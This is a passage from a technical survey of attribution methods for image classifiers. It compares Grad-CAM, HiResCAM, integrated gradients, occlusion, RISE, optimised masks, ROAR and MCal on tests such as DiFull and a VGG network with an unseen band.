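With more than one input, the method can still miss an influence. One example is the earlier function f(a, b) = max(0, a − b) at a = 2 and b = 5, with a baseline of zero for both inputs. All along the path b is larger than a, so every gradient is zero and both inputs score zero. Completeness holds because the output is 0 at both ends of the path, but setting only b to 0 would raise the output to 2.

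Choosing a baseline also raises the same problem as choosing a fill value. In the one-input example, a baseline of 3 gives a score of zero, because f(3) and f(2) are both 1.

In practice, programs approximate the integral in integrated gradients by computing a few dozen gradients. With 50 steps on a ResNet-18, this took 132 milliseconds per image, compared with 11 for the plain gradient (Katakam, 2026, *AGOP as Explanation*).

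### Grad-CAM and HiResCAM

Grad-CAM works on the activation maps of a late convolutional layer. Let B_v be the map of channel v, with h × w positions. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the whole map to get one weight per channel, and then adds up the weighted maps:

α_v = (1/hw) Σ ∂f_c/∂B_v[i, j], summed over all positions

Grad-CAM[i, j] = max(0, Σ α_v B_v[i, j]), summed over the channels

The result is a small grid, which the program enlarges to the size of the image. HiResCAM, introduced in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020), leaves out the averaging and multiplies each activation by the gradient at its own position:

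HiResCAM[i, j] = max(0, Σ ∂f_c/∂B_v[i, j] · B_v[i, j])

The distinction matters when later layers treat positions differently. Suppose there is one channel with two positions, and the class score is the activation at the upper position.

| | Upper position | Lower position |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 3 | 5 |
| Gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM (weight 0.5) | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| HiResCAM | 3 | 0 |

Grad-CAM gives the higher score to the position that has no connection to the output. The gradient there is correctly zero, but Grad-CAM's averaging spreads the upper position's gradient over the whole map.

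This error can't occur at the last convolutional layer of an ordinary ResNet-50. Global average pooling followed by one linear layer gives all 49 positions the same gradient, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same map.

Both methods also discard negative totals, which hides influence. A position with evidence against the class gets a score of zero, although changing it could change the prediction. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021) make this point about the original class activation map in *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution*. They also note that adding a constant to all the class scores changes the map but not the softmax output.

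### A network with an unseen band

In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) tested Grad-CAM and related methods on a network whose output does not depend on the bottom of the image. The network is a variant of VGG16 whose last activation maps have 14 rows. In the first dense layer, they fixed the weights for the lower nine rows at zero throughout training, so only the upper five rows can affect the output.

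They traced the unused rows back to the image to find out which pixels this excludes. The table shows the rows that remain connected at each layer, starting from the five at the top. Each 3 × 3 convolution adds one row at the lower edge, and each pooling layer doubles the number of rows.

| Going back through | Connected rows | Rows in the layer |
|---|---|---|
| First dense layer | 5 | 14 |
| Block 5 (three convolutions) | 8 | 14 |
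| Pooling and block 4 (three convolutions) | 19 | 28 |
| Pooling and block 3 (three convolutions) | 41 | 56 |
| Pooling and block 2 (two convolutions) | 84 | 112 |
| Pooling and block 1 (two convolutions) | 170 | 224 |

The lowest 54 rows of pixels, 24 per cent of the image, have no connection to the output. We can find them by propagating a mask backwards from the output, where a position stays connected if at least one of the units it feeds is connected. Applying the strict rule forwards gives the same answer. If we hide the lowest 54 rows, 84 rows remain after the first pooling layer, then 41, 19 and 8, and finally the five that the dense layer uses. Hiding one more row would leave only four of those five.

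#### The theorem

Taimeskhanov and colleagues first prove a result about a much smaller, untrained network. It has one convolution with V filters, a ReLU, max pooling and one linear layer, in which the weights for the lower half of the map are zero. All other weights are random draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If V is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM score at a position is at least

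((V − 20)/√V) · √(h′w′/16π) · (σ²/hw) · ‖m‖

Here h × w and h′ × w′ are the sizes of the map before and after pooling, m is the patch of the image under the position, and ‖m‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. The bound is positive wherever the patch isn't completely black, and it is the same for connected and unconnected positions.

This happens because each channel's weight comes from the upper half but also multiplies the lower half. The weights are random, so the weighted sum at any position is as likely to be negative as positive. Grad-CAM sets the negative sums to zero, which leaves a positive average.

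The theorem is weaker than it may sound, because at any given unconnected position, about half of such random networks would produce a score of zero. Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that the result covers only networks at the start of training. They add that a single linear layer has been the usual design since ResNet, but a ResNet averages over positions before that layer, which rules out this failure at its last map.

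#### Scores after training

The more convincing evidence comes from the VGG variant, which was trained on ImageNet. Its top prediction was correct for 66.5 per cent of validation images, against 71.5 per cent for the same network without the zeroed weights, so it is a usable classifier.

They then built two sets of 100 images, each image with one animal in the connected part and another of the same class in the unseen band. STACK-MIX joins the upper 170 rows of one ImageNet photograph to the lower 54 rows of another. The join is obvious, so for STACK-GEN they had an image generator draw one animal on top of another, then cropped the result so that one animal lay mostly in the band.

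The measure is the square root of the summed squared scores in the band, divided by the same quantity for the whole map and multiplied by 100. It is 0 for a perfect map and would be about 49 for a uniform one.

| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
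| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| EigenCAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Because the measure uses square roots, the errors look larger than they would as shares of the map's summed squares. A score of 22.7 means that about 5 per cent of that sum lies in the band. But the correct amount is zero, and a user who saw the lower animal highlighted would reasonably conclude that the network had used it.

Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM set their channel weights with removal tests instead of gradients. Score-CAM runs the network on masked images, and Ablation-CAM switches off one channel at a time. Both still give the band a score because they also apply one weight to each whole map.

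HiResCAM avoids this failure because the zeroed weights make the gradient exactly zero in the lower nine rows. The 2020 HiResCAM paper proves that the method's maps reflect the locations a network used if the network ends in one fully connected layer. This network has three such layers, so the proof doesn't apply, and HiResCAM's score of zero follows from the zeroed weights alone.

HiResCAM makes the opposite error, so a blank area in an enlarged map does not prove that the pixels under it are unused. The enlarged HiResCAM map is blank over the lowest 136 rows of pixels, or 61 per cent of the image, but only 54 of those rows are unconnected. The other 82 can affect the output through the upper five rows of the last map, whose receptive fields extend far below the patch of image they are drawn over.

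### Disconnected subimages

A common test before this one was the grid pointing game, or GridPG. The tester arranges four photographs of different classes in a 2 × 2 grid and asks for an explanation of one class. The score is the share of positive attribution that falls on the right photograph:

L = positive attribution in the right cell / positive attribution in the whole grid

A uniform map scores 0.25. The network processes the whole grid, so all four photographs can influence every class score. If a grid contains two breeds of dog, the second dog may contribute to the class score for the first breed, and an accurate explanation would lose points for showing this.

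In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) remove this ambiguity with a test called DiFull ("fully disconnected"). They pass each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and give it its own classification head, so the other three photographs cannot affect its scores. They also put photographs of the same class in the top-left and bottom-right corners, to catch methods that highlight anything resembling the class even if the network didn't use it.

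DiPart is a milder version in which the convolutional layers process the whole grid and only the heads are separate, so receptive fields near the borders extend into neighbouring photographs, as they do in an ordinary network.

The 2022 experiments tested VGG11 and ResNet18, using only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99 per cent confidence. Each test used 2,000 attributions per method. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) extended the experiments to VGG19, ResNet152 and other convolutional networks in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* and found similar results. They applied every method at the input, at a middle layer and at the last convolutional layer. The table summarises the main findings. "Input × gradient" multiplies each value by its gradient, occlusion slides a blank square over the image, and RISE averages the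 effects of many random masks.

| Method | GridPG at the input | GridPG at the last layer | DiFull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, input × gradient | Poor | Good | Nearly perfect at every layer |
| Grad-CAM | Poor | Good | Worse than on GridPG at the last layer |
| Occlusion | Weaker than at later layers | Good | Good, slightly worse at later layers |
| RISE | Poor | Poor | Poor |

The gradient methods do well on DiFull because the gradient with respect to a disconnected photograph is zero. Their small remaining errors at later layers come from enlarging the maps. On DiPart, they score lower at layers closer to the input, but this isn't necessarily a fault, because the neighbouring photographs there have some connection to the output.

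Grad-CAM highlights both photographs of the repeated class, although only one can affect the score. This error also occurs in ResNets, because each head connects to only one quarter of the grid, but Grad-CAM's averaging spreads the head's gradient over all four. Layer-CAM avoids this error because it weights each position separately.

RISE fails for another reason. Each random mask covers pixels in several photographs, so RISE also assigns importance to disconnected pixels that happen to be visible together with important ones.

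At the last layer, integrated gradients and input × gradient located the right photograph about as well as Grad-CAM. Integrated gradients have a reputation for noisier maps than Grad-CAM, but people usually apply them at the input and Grad-CAM at the last layer, where only the classification head is left to explain. Rao and colleagues suggest integrated gradients and input × gradient at the last layer as an alternative to Grad-CAM for users who need only a coarse map. A map computed at the input covers the whole network and shows finer detail, but is harder to interpret.

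On VGG19, integrated gradients computed at the input and smoothed with a wide Gaussian kernel beat Grad-CAM at the last layer on GridPG. Smoothing also improved the GridPG results of input × gradient on VGG19, but not on networks with batch normalisation. Smoothing moves some attribution across the borders between photographs, which slightly lowers the DiFull score.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which replaces the chain rule with other rules for passing scores backwards, had the best results overall, but these results depended heavily on the settings. Rao and colleagues also show that one can rewrite a network without changing its outputs so that LRP gives high scores to pixels with no influence, whereas an exact gradient would stay at zero for those pixels.

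They recommend using DiFull as a check that every method should pass, and comparing methods at the same layer. Passing isn't sufficient, because DiFull doesn't measure whether a method ranks the pixels correctly within the connected photograph.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*Attribution Through the Decoder* (Bin Zaqy and Bent, 2026) studies networks that predict directions or rotations. The irrelevant part of the image affects the network's raw output but cannot change the final prediction. In the simplest case, the raw output is a pair of numbers, and a fixed last step keeps only its direction, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) give the same prediction. One half of each synthetic image determines the direction, and the other half determines only the length.

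Gradient-based maps computed on the raw output put between 24 and 72 per cent of their attribution on the half that determines length. (The version of Grad-CAM in this test weights activations by the size of the gradient, unlike the standard one.) These gradients were calculated correctly, but they should have been taken of the output after the last step. When Bin Zaqy and Bent included that step in the gradient calculation, the share on that half fell to less than 0.1 per cent.

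A connection test would do no better than the raw gradients here. Both numbers in the pair depend on both halves of the image, so the strict rule would mark the prediction as possibly affected by either half. The effects on the two numbers cancel, and the gradient through the last step reflects this.

The figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary networks, because Bin Zaqy and Bent processed the two halves in separate branches. As they mixed more of the first half's features into the length branch, the gap between the two kinds of gradient map shrank by 38 per cent. In networks that processed both halves together, the Grad-CAM and HiResCAM versions differed by less than one percentage point, although those networks also had a different architecture.

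Other recent tests use the data, not the network's connections, to establish which inputs matter. Katakam used 8 × 8 images from the XAI-TRIS benchmark, in which a four-pixel shape determines the class. The table shows the share of attribution that falls inside the shape; random scores would put about 6 per cent there.

| How the shape appears | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
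| Brighter than the background, fixed place | 30% | 37% | 10% |
| Multiplies the background, fixed place | 17% | 6% | 2% |
| Random place and rotation | 35% | 78% | 10% |

Integrated gradients did far better than the other methods when the shape moved, but no better than chance when the shape multiplied the background. Grad-CAM did badly on every task, partly because the network's last feature maps were only 3 × 3. No method worked well on a fourth task, where the class depended on a combination of pixels and could not be determined from any single pixel.

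These answers are less certain than DiFull's, because a network may use pixels outside the shape. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses a version of XAI-TRIS with noise that spreads across neighbouring pixels. Suppose a pixel in the shape holds signal plus noise, and a background pixel holds only the same noise. A good classifier can subtract the background pixel from the shape pixel to recover the signal. The background pixel then influences the output, with a gradient of −1, but the benchmark counts any score there as an error.

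In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) try to exclude such effects by placing geometric shapes on crowded backgrounds drawn from the same collection for every class, so the background can't help to predict the class. They infer from test accuracy of around 99 per cent that the networks rely on the shapes. That is plausible, but a background that doesn't help to predict the class can still change a score.

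GridPG is also still used. *DAVE* (2026) applies it to vision transformers, and *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applies a version of it to 12 attribution methods. The objection about similar-looking photographs still applies, and it is arguably more serious for transformers because their attention layers connect all parts of the grid from the start.

### Mask propagation on the same tests

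Neither Taimeskhanov and colleagues nor Rao and colleagues evaluated mask propagation as an attribution method, but we can work out how it would perform. If we hide the unseen band in the VGG variant and run the network with layer masking, the update rule turns the mask into all ones after the fourth pooling layer, so it no longer shows where the band is. But the upper five rows of the last map keep their original values because no hidden pixel lies in their receptive fields. The output therefore doesn't change, and the band correctly gets a score of zero. The same holds for ConvAD at τ = 0, and in DiFull for any disconnected photograph.

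Painting the band black, or filling it with anything else, would also pass these tests, because a hidden region with no connection to the output can't affect it. The tests therefore can't show that layer masking or ConvAD is better than grey-out. Missingness bias arises only in connected regions, where the tests provide no correct answer to compare with.

They do support the strict connection test, which locates the unseen band to the exact row of pixels. They also show the risk of turning activations or channel weights into a map of the image without checking connections. Propagating masks inside RISE would not fix its error on DiFull, because random masks would still group disconnected pixels with important ones.

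Gradients take much less computation than removing inputs one at a time. One forward and one backward pass give a score for every pixel, while removing each 16 × 16 patch of a photograph in turn takes 196 runs, and removing each pixel takes 50,176. Gradients also remain informative in networks such as ResNet-50, where the strict rule excludes almost nothing. A tester can use gradients to choose promising regions, then mask those regions to measure their effect. This selection may miss saturated pixels, so a low gradient is not a good reason to leave a region untested.

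## Comparison with replacing pixels

Most tests of influence change the image without changing the network. The tester has to decide which regions to hide and what to replace them with. Mask propagation concerns only the second decision, so the tester still needs a way to choose the regions.

### Occlusion maps, RISE and optimised masks

An occlusion map is made by sliding a patch over an image and recording the classifier's output at each position. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) did this with a grey square. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, used a square 64 pixels wide that moved 8 pixels at a time. On a 224-pixel image, that gives 21 positions in each direction, so the classifier must run 441 times. The map can miss redundant evidence. If either of a dog's ears is enough for the classifier to identify the class, hiding one ear doesn't change the output,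 so both ears look irrelevant.

RISE, the method Petsiuk and colleagues propose, hides many regions at once. It runs the network on N randomly masked copies of the image and gives pixel p the score

S(p) = Σ f(x ⊙ Mᵢ) Mᵢ(p) / (N · E[M(p)])

where f is the class score, Mᵢ is the i-th mask and E[M(p)] is the mask's average value at p. For masks of ones and zeros, this estimates the average class score over the masks that keep p, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out. RISE doesn't subtract the average over masks that hide p, so an irrelevant pixel doesn't score zero. Suppose the class score is 1 when region a is visible and 0 otherwise, and each region is visible half the time. Region a then scores 1, and an irrelevant region b scores 0.5.

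To make a mask, RISE draws a 7 × 7 grid of random ones and zeros, enlarges it smoothly to 256 × 256 and cuts out a 224 × 224 piece at a random offset. This avoids sharp edges but leaves many pixels dimmed instead of hidden. Layer masking and ConvAD need masks of ones and zeros, so a tester would have to round RISE's masks first. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50.

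Optimised masks replace random sampling with a search. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, look for the smallest deletion that makes the class score collapse. They minimise

λ Σ (1 − m(p)) + f_c(x hidden according to m)

where the sum counts the hidden pixels and λ sets the price of hiding one. In the reverse version, they look for the smallest visible area that keeps the score high. Gradient descent adjusts the mask over 300 iterations, each with a forward and a backward pass.

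Such a search can find masks that change the network's output without hiding the relevant object. In one example, the mask added sharp shapes to the sky but left the pole visible. Fong and Vedaldi reduce the problem by using a coarse 28 × 28 mask, penalising abrupt changes in it and shifting it slightly at random.

The result also depends on λ, which has no natural value. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) instead fixes the visible area and searches for the mask of that size with the highest class score. To enforce the area, the method sorts the mask's values and penalizes their squared differences from the sorted values of an ideal mask. If two of four pixels should be visible, the values 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 1 are compared with 0, 0, 1 and 1, for a penalty of 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0 = 0.14. The search takes 1,600 iterations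 for each of six areas, or 9,600 in total.

For a photograph of a porcupine, keeping about 15 per cent of the image and blurring the rest gave a higher score than the whole image. The hidden part may have contained evidence against "porcupine", or the blur may have added evidence for it. The score alone isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, and a more thorough search for masks wouldn't help.

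### Blurring

Blurring part of an image avoids the sharp borders that a black or grey patch creates. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that a classifier may label an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background as a balloon, and that a blurred background makes this less likely.

Blurring removes only fine detail. A Gaussian blur of width σ multiplies the contrast of a regular pattern with wavelength L by exp(−2π²σ²/L²). With σ = 10 pixels, the value that Fong and Vedaldi use, a pattern that repeats every 20 pixels keeps less than 1 per cent of its contrast, one that repeats every 50 keeps 45 per cent, and one that repeats every 100 keeps 82 per cent. A large animal's colour and rough outline therefore survive. If blurring a region doesn't change the prediction, the network may still be using that region.

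### Inpainting and averaging over plausible contents

In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) represent the absence of a region by the average prediction over what that region might have contained. Covert and colleagues later applied the same definition to transformers.

A generative model fills in the hidden pixels. Averaging over possible fills separately for every possible region would take far too long, so FIDO learns a probability of hiding each pixel, sampling masks and fills as it learns. This took about a minute per image on a 2018 GPU.

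Six ways of filling in removed pixels were compared on ResNet: the mean colour, blur, noise, the average of nearby visible pixels, and the outputs of two generative models. The stronger generative model produced the masks that extended least outside the object's bounding box. This is evidence for realistic fills only if the network uses the object and not its surroundings.

Replacing pixels with the average of nearby pixels is similar to applying neighbour padding once, to the image itself. This fill is far simpler than a generative model, but it beat the mean colour, blur and noise in a separate test that removed pixels in order of importance. The test filled the removed pixels with the stronger generative model, which may have favoured fills that resemble their surroundings. Still, the result suggests that a simple fill at the input can capture some of the benefit of neighbour padding without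 access to the network's layers.

Generative fills can restore a hidden snout, which can greatly affect the result. Suppose a classifier gives "dog" a score of 95 per cent with a snout and 50 per cent without one, and the generative model draws a snout in 98 per cent of its samples. The average score is 0.98 × 95 + 0.02 × 50 = 94.1 per cent, so hiding the snout seems to lower the score by less than one percentage point. This correctly measures what the snout adds once the rest of the dog is known, but it would mislead someone who wants to know whether the network uses snouts.

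The result also depends on the generative model's abilities. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) used an inpainting model in LIME and in occlusion maps. This made LIME's maps more stable for some kinds of image, apparently those the model was good at inpainting. The paper suggests using a model that also receives the class, but if that class is "dog", such a model would be even more likely to put the snout back.

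### Retraining on masked images

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, take the opposite approach and make the network familiar with the fill. Their test, ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), measures whether an attribution method finds informative pixels:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image by importance.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels with the mean colour.
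3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger drop means a better ranking.

The argument for retraining comes from a test that ranked pixels at random. Replacing 90 per cent of the pixels in this random order lowered an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from about 77 to 0.5 per cent. A ResNet-50 trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.5 per cent, so most of the drop can't be due to a lack of usable information in the remaining pixels.

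But the retrained network may use different information from the original. Suppose an image contains two identical clues and the original network uses only one. If we remove that clue and retrain, the new network can learn to use the other and lose no accuracy. ROAR would then give a correct explanation of the original network a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that retraining changes the network and that redundant clues are a problem. They argue that a drop in accuracy after retraining is still good evidence that the removed pixels mattered to the original network, though the absence of a drop is harder to interpret.

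ROAR also takes a lot of compute. The original ROAR experiments used five separately trained networks for each share of pixels removed, so testing one attribution method at five shares on one dataset takes 25 full training runs.

### Correcting the outputs: MCal

MCal is the correction Wz + b that Sridhar and colleagues apply to a network's class scores z. For a task with four classes, W and b contain 20 numbers. They fit W and b by running the frozen network on pairs of clean and masked images and minimising the cross-entropy between the corrected prediction for the masked image and the class predicted for the clean one. This problem is convex, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. In their timing experiments, each fit took at most five seconds.

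The bias grows with the share of the input that is hidden, so they recommend a separate correction for each share. For images, they used 16 corrections, for shares from zero to 15/16.

The tests of MCal used eight medical datasets. The vision transformer ViT-B16 was used for three image datasets: Brain MRI, CheXpert (chest X-rays) and BreakHis (microscope images of breast tissue). Llama-3.1-8B (2024) was used for exam questions, and XGBoost, which combines decision trees, for tabular data. The table gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between class frequencies on masked and clean inputs, where lower is better. "Replacement" means using the mean colour in images and column means in tabular data, and shortening the text of questions. "Architecture" means blocking attention in the transformers and using XGBoost's built-in handling of missing values.

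| Dataset | No correction | Replacement | Retraining | Architecture | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 0.118 | 0.151 | 0.0007 | 0.140 | 0.0074 |
| CheXpert | 0.170 | 0.097 | 0.0267 | 0.150 | 0.0088 |
| BreakHis | 0.187 | 0.420 | 0.0219 | 0.154 | 0.0043 |
| MedQA | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.1700 | 0.027 | 0.0009 |
| MedMCQA | 0.189 | 0.259 | 0.1520 | 0.140 | 0.0090 |
| PhysioNet | 0.117 | 0.120 | 0.0056 | 0.081 | 0.0050 |
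| Breast Cancer | 0.102 | 0.144 | 0.0057 | 0.213 | 0.00002 |
| CTG | 0.106 | 0.070 | 0.0066 | 0.285 | 0.0034 |

MCal had the lowest divergence on seven of the eight datasets, and retraining had the lowest on the other. Accuracy on masked inputs stayed the same or improved. On the MRI scans, LIME's top-ranked patches also preserved more of the network's confidence after the correction. That doesn't prove the rankings improved, because MCal is fitted to recover the clean prediction from masked images and could raise confidence for any selection of patches.

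The comparison with retraining is less one-sided than the table suggests, because MCal used a separate correction for each share of the input hidden, while one retrained model had to handle all of them. Sridhar and colleagues report that MCal with a single correction for all shares usually did worse than retraining.

Because the baselines included no convolutional mask propagation, the results can't show that MCal is better than layer masking or ConvAD.

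### Can a correction to the outputs replace mask propagation?

If missingness bias is as superficial as Sridhar and colleagues conclude, much of the work of carrying masks through layers is unnecessary. Their results support this for bias that shifts a score by the same amount for every input. For example, if black patches add 3 to the score for "healthy" in every scan, subtracting 3 through the constant b removes the error completely.

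However, a lower divergence isn't always better. Suppose half of all scans show a tumour and the mask hides the tumour in half of those. A network that judged only by what is visible would answer "tumour" for 25 per cent of scans instead of 50. Its divergence would be 0.13, although it has no missingness bias. So the divergence of 0.140 for blocked attention on the MRI scans could come largely from the content that the mask hides.

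MCal would push this network back towards 50 per cent. At the best fit, the average probability of each class equals its frequency in the clean predictions, as in any fit of this kind with a constant term. MCal therefore pulls the frequencies back whether the fill or the loss of the tumour shifted them. For a test of influence, the correction should remove only the shift caused by the fill.

A more basic difficulty is that MCal receives only the class scores, not the shape of the mask, so it applies the same correction to any two masked images with the same scores. Suppose one photograph gets a high score for "sunglasses" because a lens is still visible, and another gets the same scores because the masked region is shaped like sunglasses. MCal cannot lower the second "sunglasses" score without also lowering the first. The mask's shape might affect the scores of other classes in a recognisable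 way, but MCal could learn to use this only if it were fitted on data that included masks shaped like objects.

Including them could make things worse. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* describes a task in which a classifier must tell whether an object is on the left or the right. If each mask hides exactly the object, the position of the hole reveals the answer. Suppose the network mistakes a hole on the left for evidence of an object on the right. MCal would reverse the two scores, because it is fitted to match the clean prediction. The corrected classifier would then be right every time, with a divergence of zero, even though the object is hidden in every image.

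MCal can therefore correct skewed class frequencies, but it doesn't reliably remove information carried by the mask's shape. Layer masking reduces but doesn't eliminate a standard ResNet-50's use of that information. The two methods could be combined by fitting MCal to the scores that layer masking produces. One could compare them directly by running the broken-mask test on a convolutional network with grey-out, grey-out plus MCal, and layer masking.

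### Access and cost

| Method | What it changes | Access needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion map | Image | Outputs | 441 runs per image |
| RISE | Image | Outputs | 4,000 to 8,000 runs per image |
| Optimised mask | Image | Gradients | 300 forward and backward passes; 9,600 for extremal perturbations |
| FIDO | Image | Gradients and a generative model | About a minute per image in 2018 |
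| ROAR | Image and network | Training data and the means to train | 25 trainings per attribution method and dataset |
| MCal | Class scores | Class scores and sample images | Seconds to fit, plus runs on the sample images |
| Layer masking, ConvAD | Computation inside the network | All layers | One modified run per mask |

The last row gives the computation needed to hide a single region. An occlusion map made with layer masking would still take 441 runs. Updating the mask adds little computation to each run because the mask has one channel, while a layer may have hundreds. However, neighbour padding also has to process every channel.

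### The case for plain replacement

Many commercial models are available only through an interface that accepts an image and returns an answer. A tester can always paint over part of the image, but can't use mask propagation or any method that needs gradients. Even MCal needs class scores. Sridhar and colleagues applied it to GPT-4o-mini, a closed model from 2024, but note that some interfaces don't provide the scores.

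Plain replacement also tests the network that people use, and anyone with the same altered image can check whether the prediction changes. Layer masking and ConvAD test a modified computation that never takes place in normal use.

On networks whose training included grey areas, replacing pixels with grey kept accuracy higher than layer masking, a form of mask propagation. The outline of an object could still influence the prediction, so grey is a sensible default for such networks when the masks are unrelated to the object's shape. A tester can check a fill using only the network's outputs, by hiding patches of plain background and seeing whether the predictions stay the same.

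### Why agreement is weak evidence

Similar methods can share an error, so a tester who runs several and trusts what they agree on may still be misled. Black-out and grey-out both let the outline of sunglasses influence the prediction, so their agreement is weak evidence about the face's influence. Chanchal and colleagues found that pixel sets from different constant fills overlapped more with one another than with ConvAD's, which could mean that the fills were right or that they shared an artefact.

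Two methods can also disagree when both are correct. Suppose a network recognises a dog from either its face or its tail. A deletion test shows that the face is unnecessary, because the network still recognises the dog without it. A preservation test shows that the face is sufficient, because the network recognises the dog from the face alone. In the snout example, the generative fill and the result without a snout differ by 44 points because they define absence differently, and neither contains a calculation error.

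The same problem affects the tests for choosing between attribution methods. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* reports that these tests often give contradictory rankings depending on whether they remove the most or the least important pixels first. ROAD, the test the paper proposes, makes the rankings more consistent, but they can still favour the wrong method.

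*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* supports its method with deletion tests, ROAD and measures of how well the maps locate the object, and calls the combined evidence "triangulated". Because these tests have different weaknesses, their agreement is more informative than agreement between two fill colours. But the location measures assume that the network uses the object, and deletion tests and ROAD each depend on a particular fill. *Rethinking explanation evaluation under the retraining scheme* (2026) still describes the lack of a known correct answer as the central difficulty.

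Agreement is stronger evidence once the tester has defined what "absent" means. For example, if "absent" means that the region could have held any ordinary background, the tester can fill it with many real backgrounds and measure how often the prediction stays the same. A masking method that predicts those results well works well for that question, even if it disagrees with a method designed for a different question.
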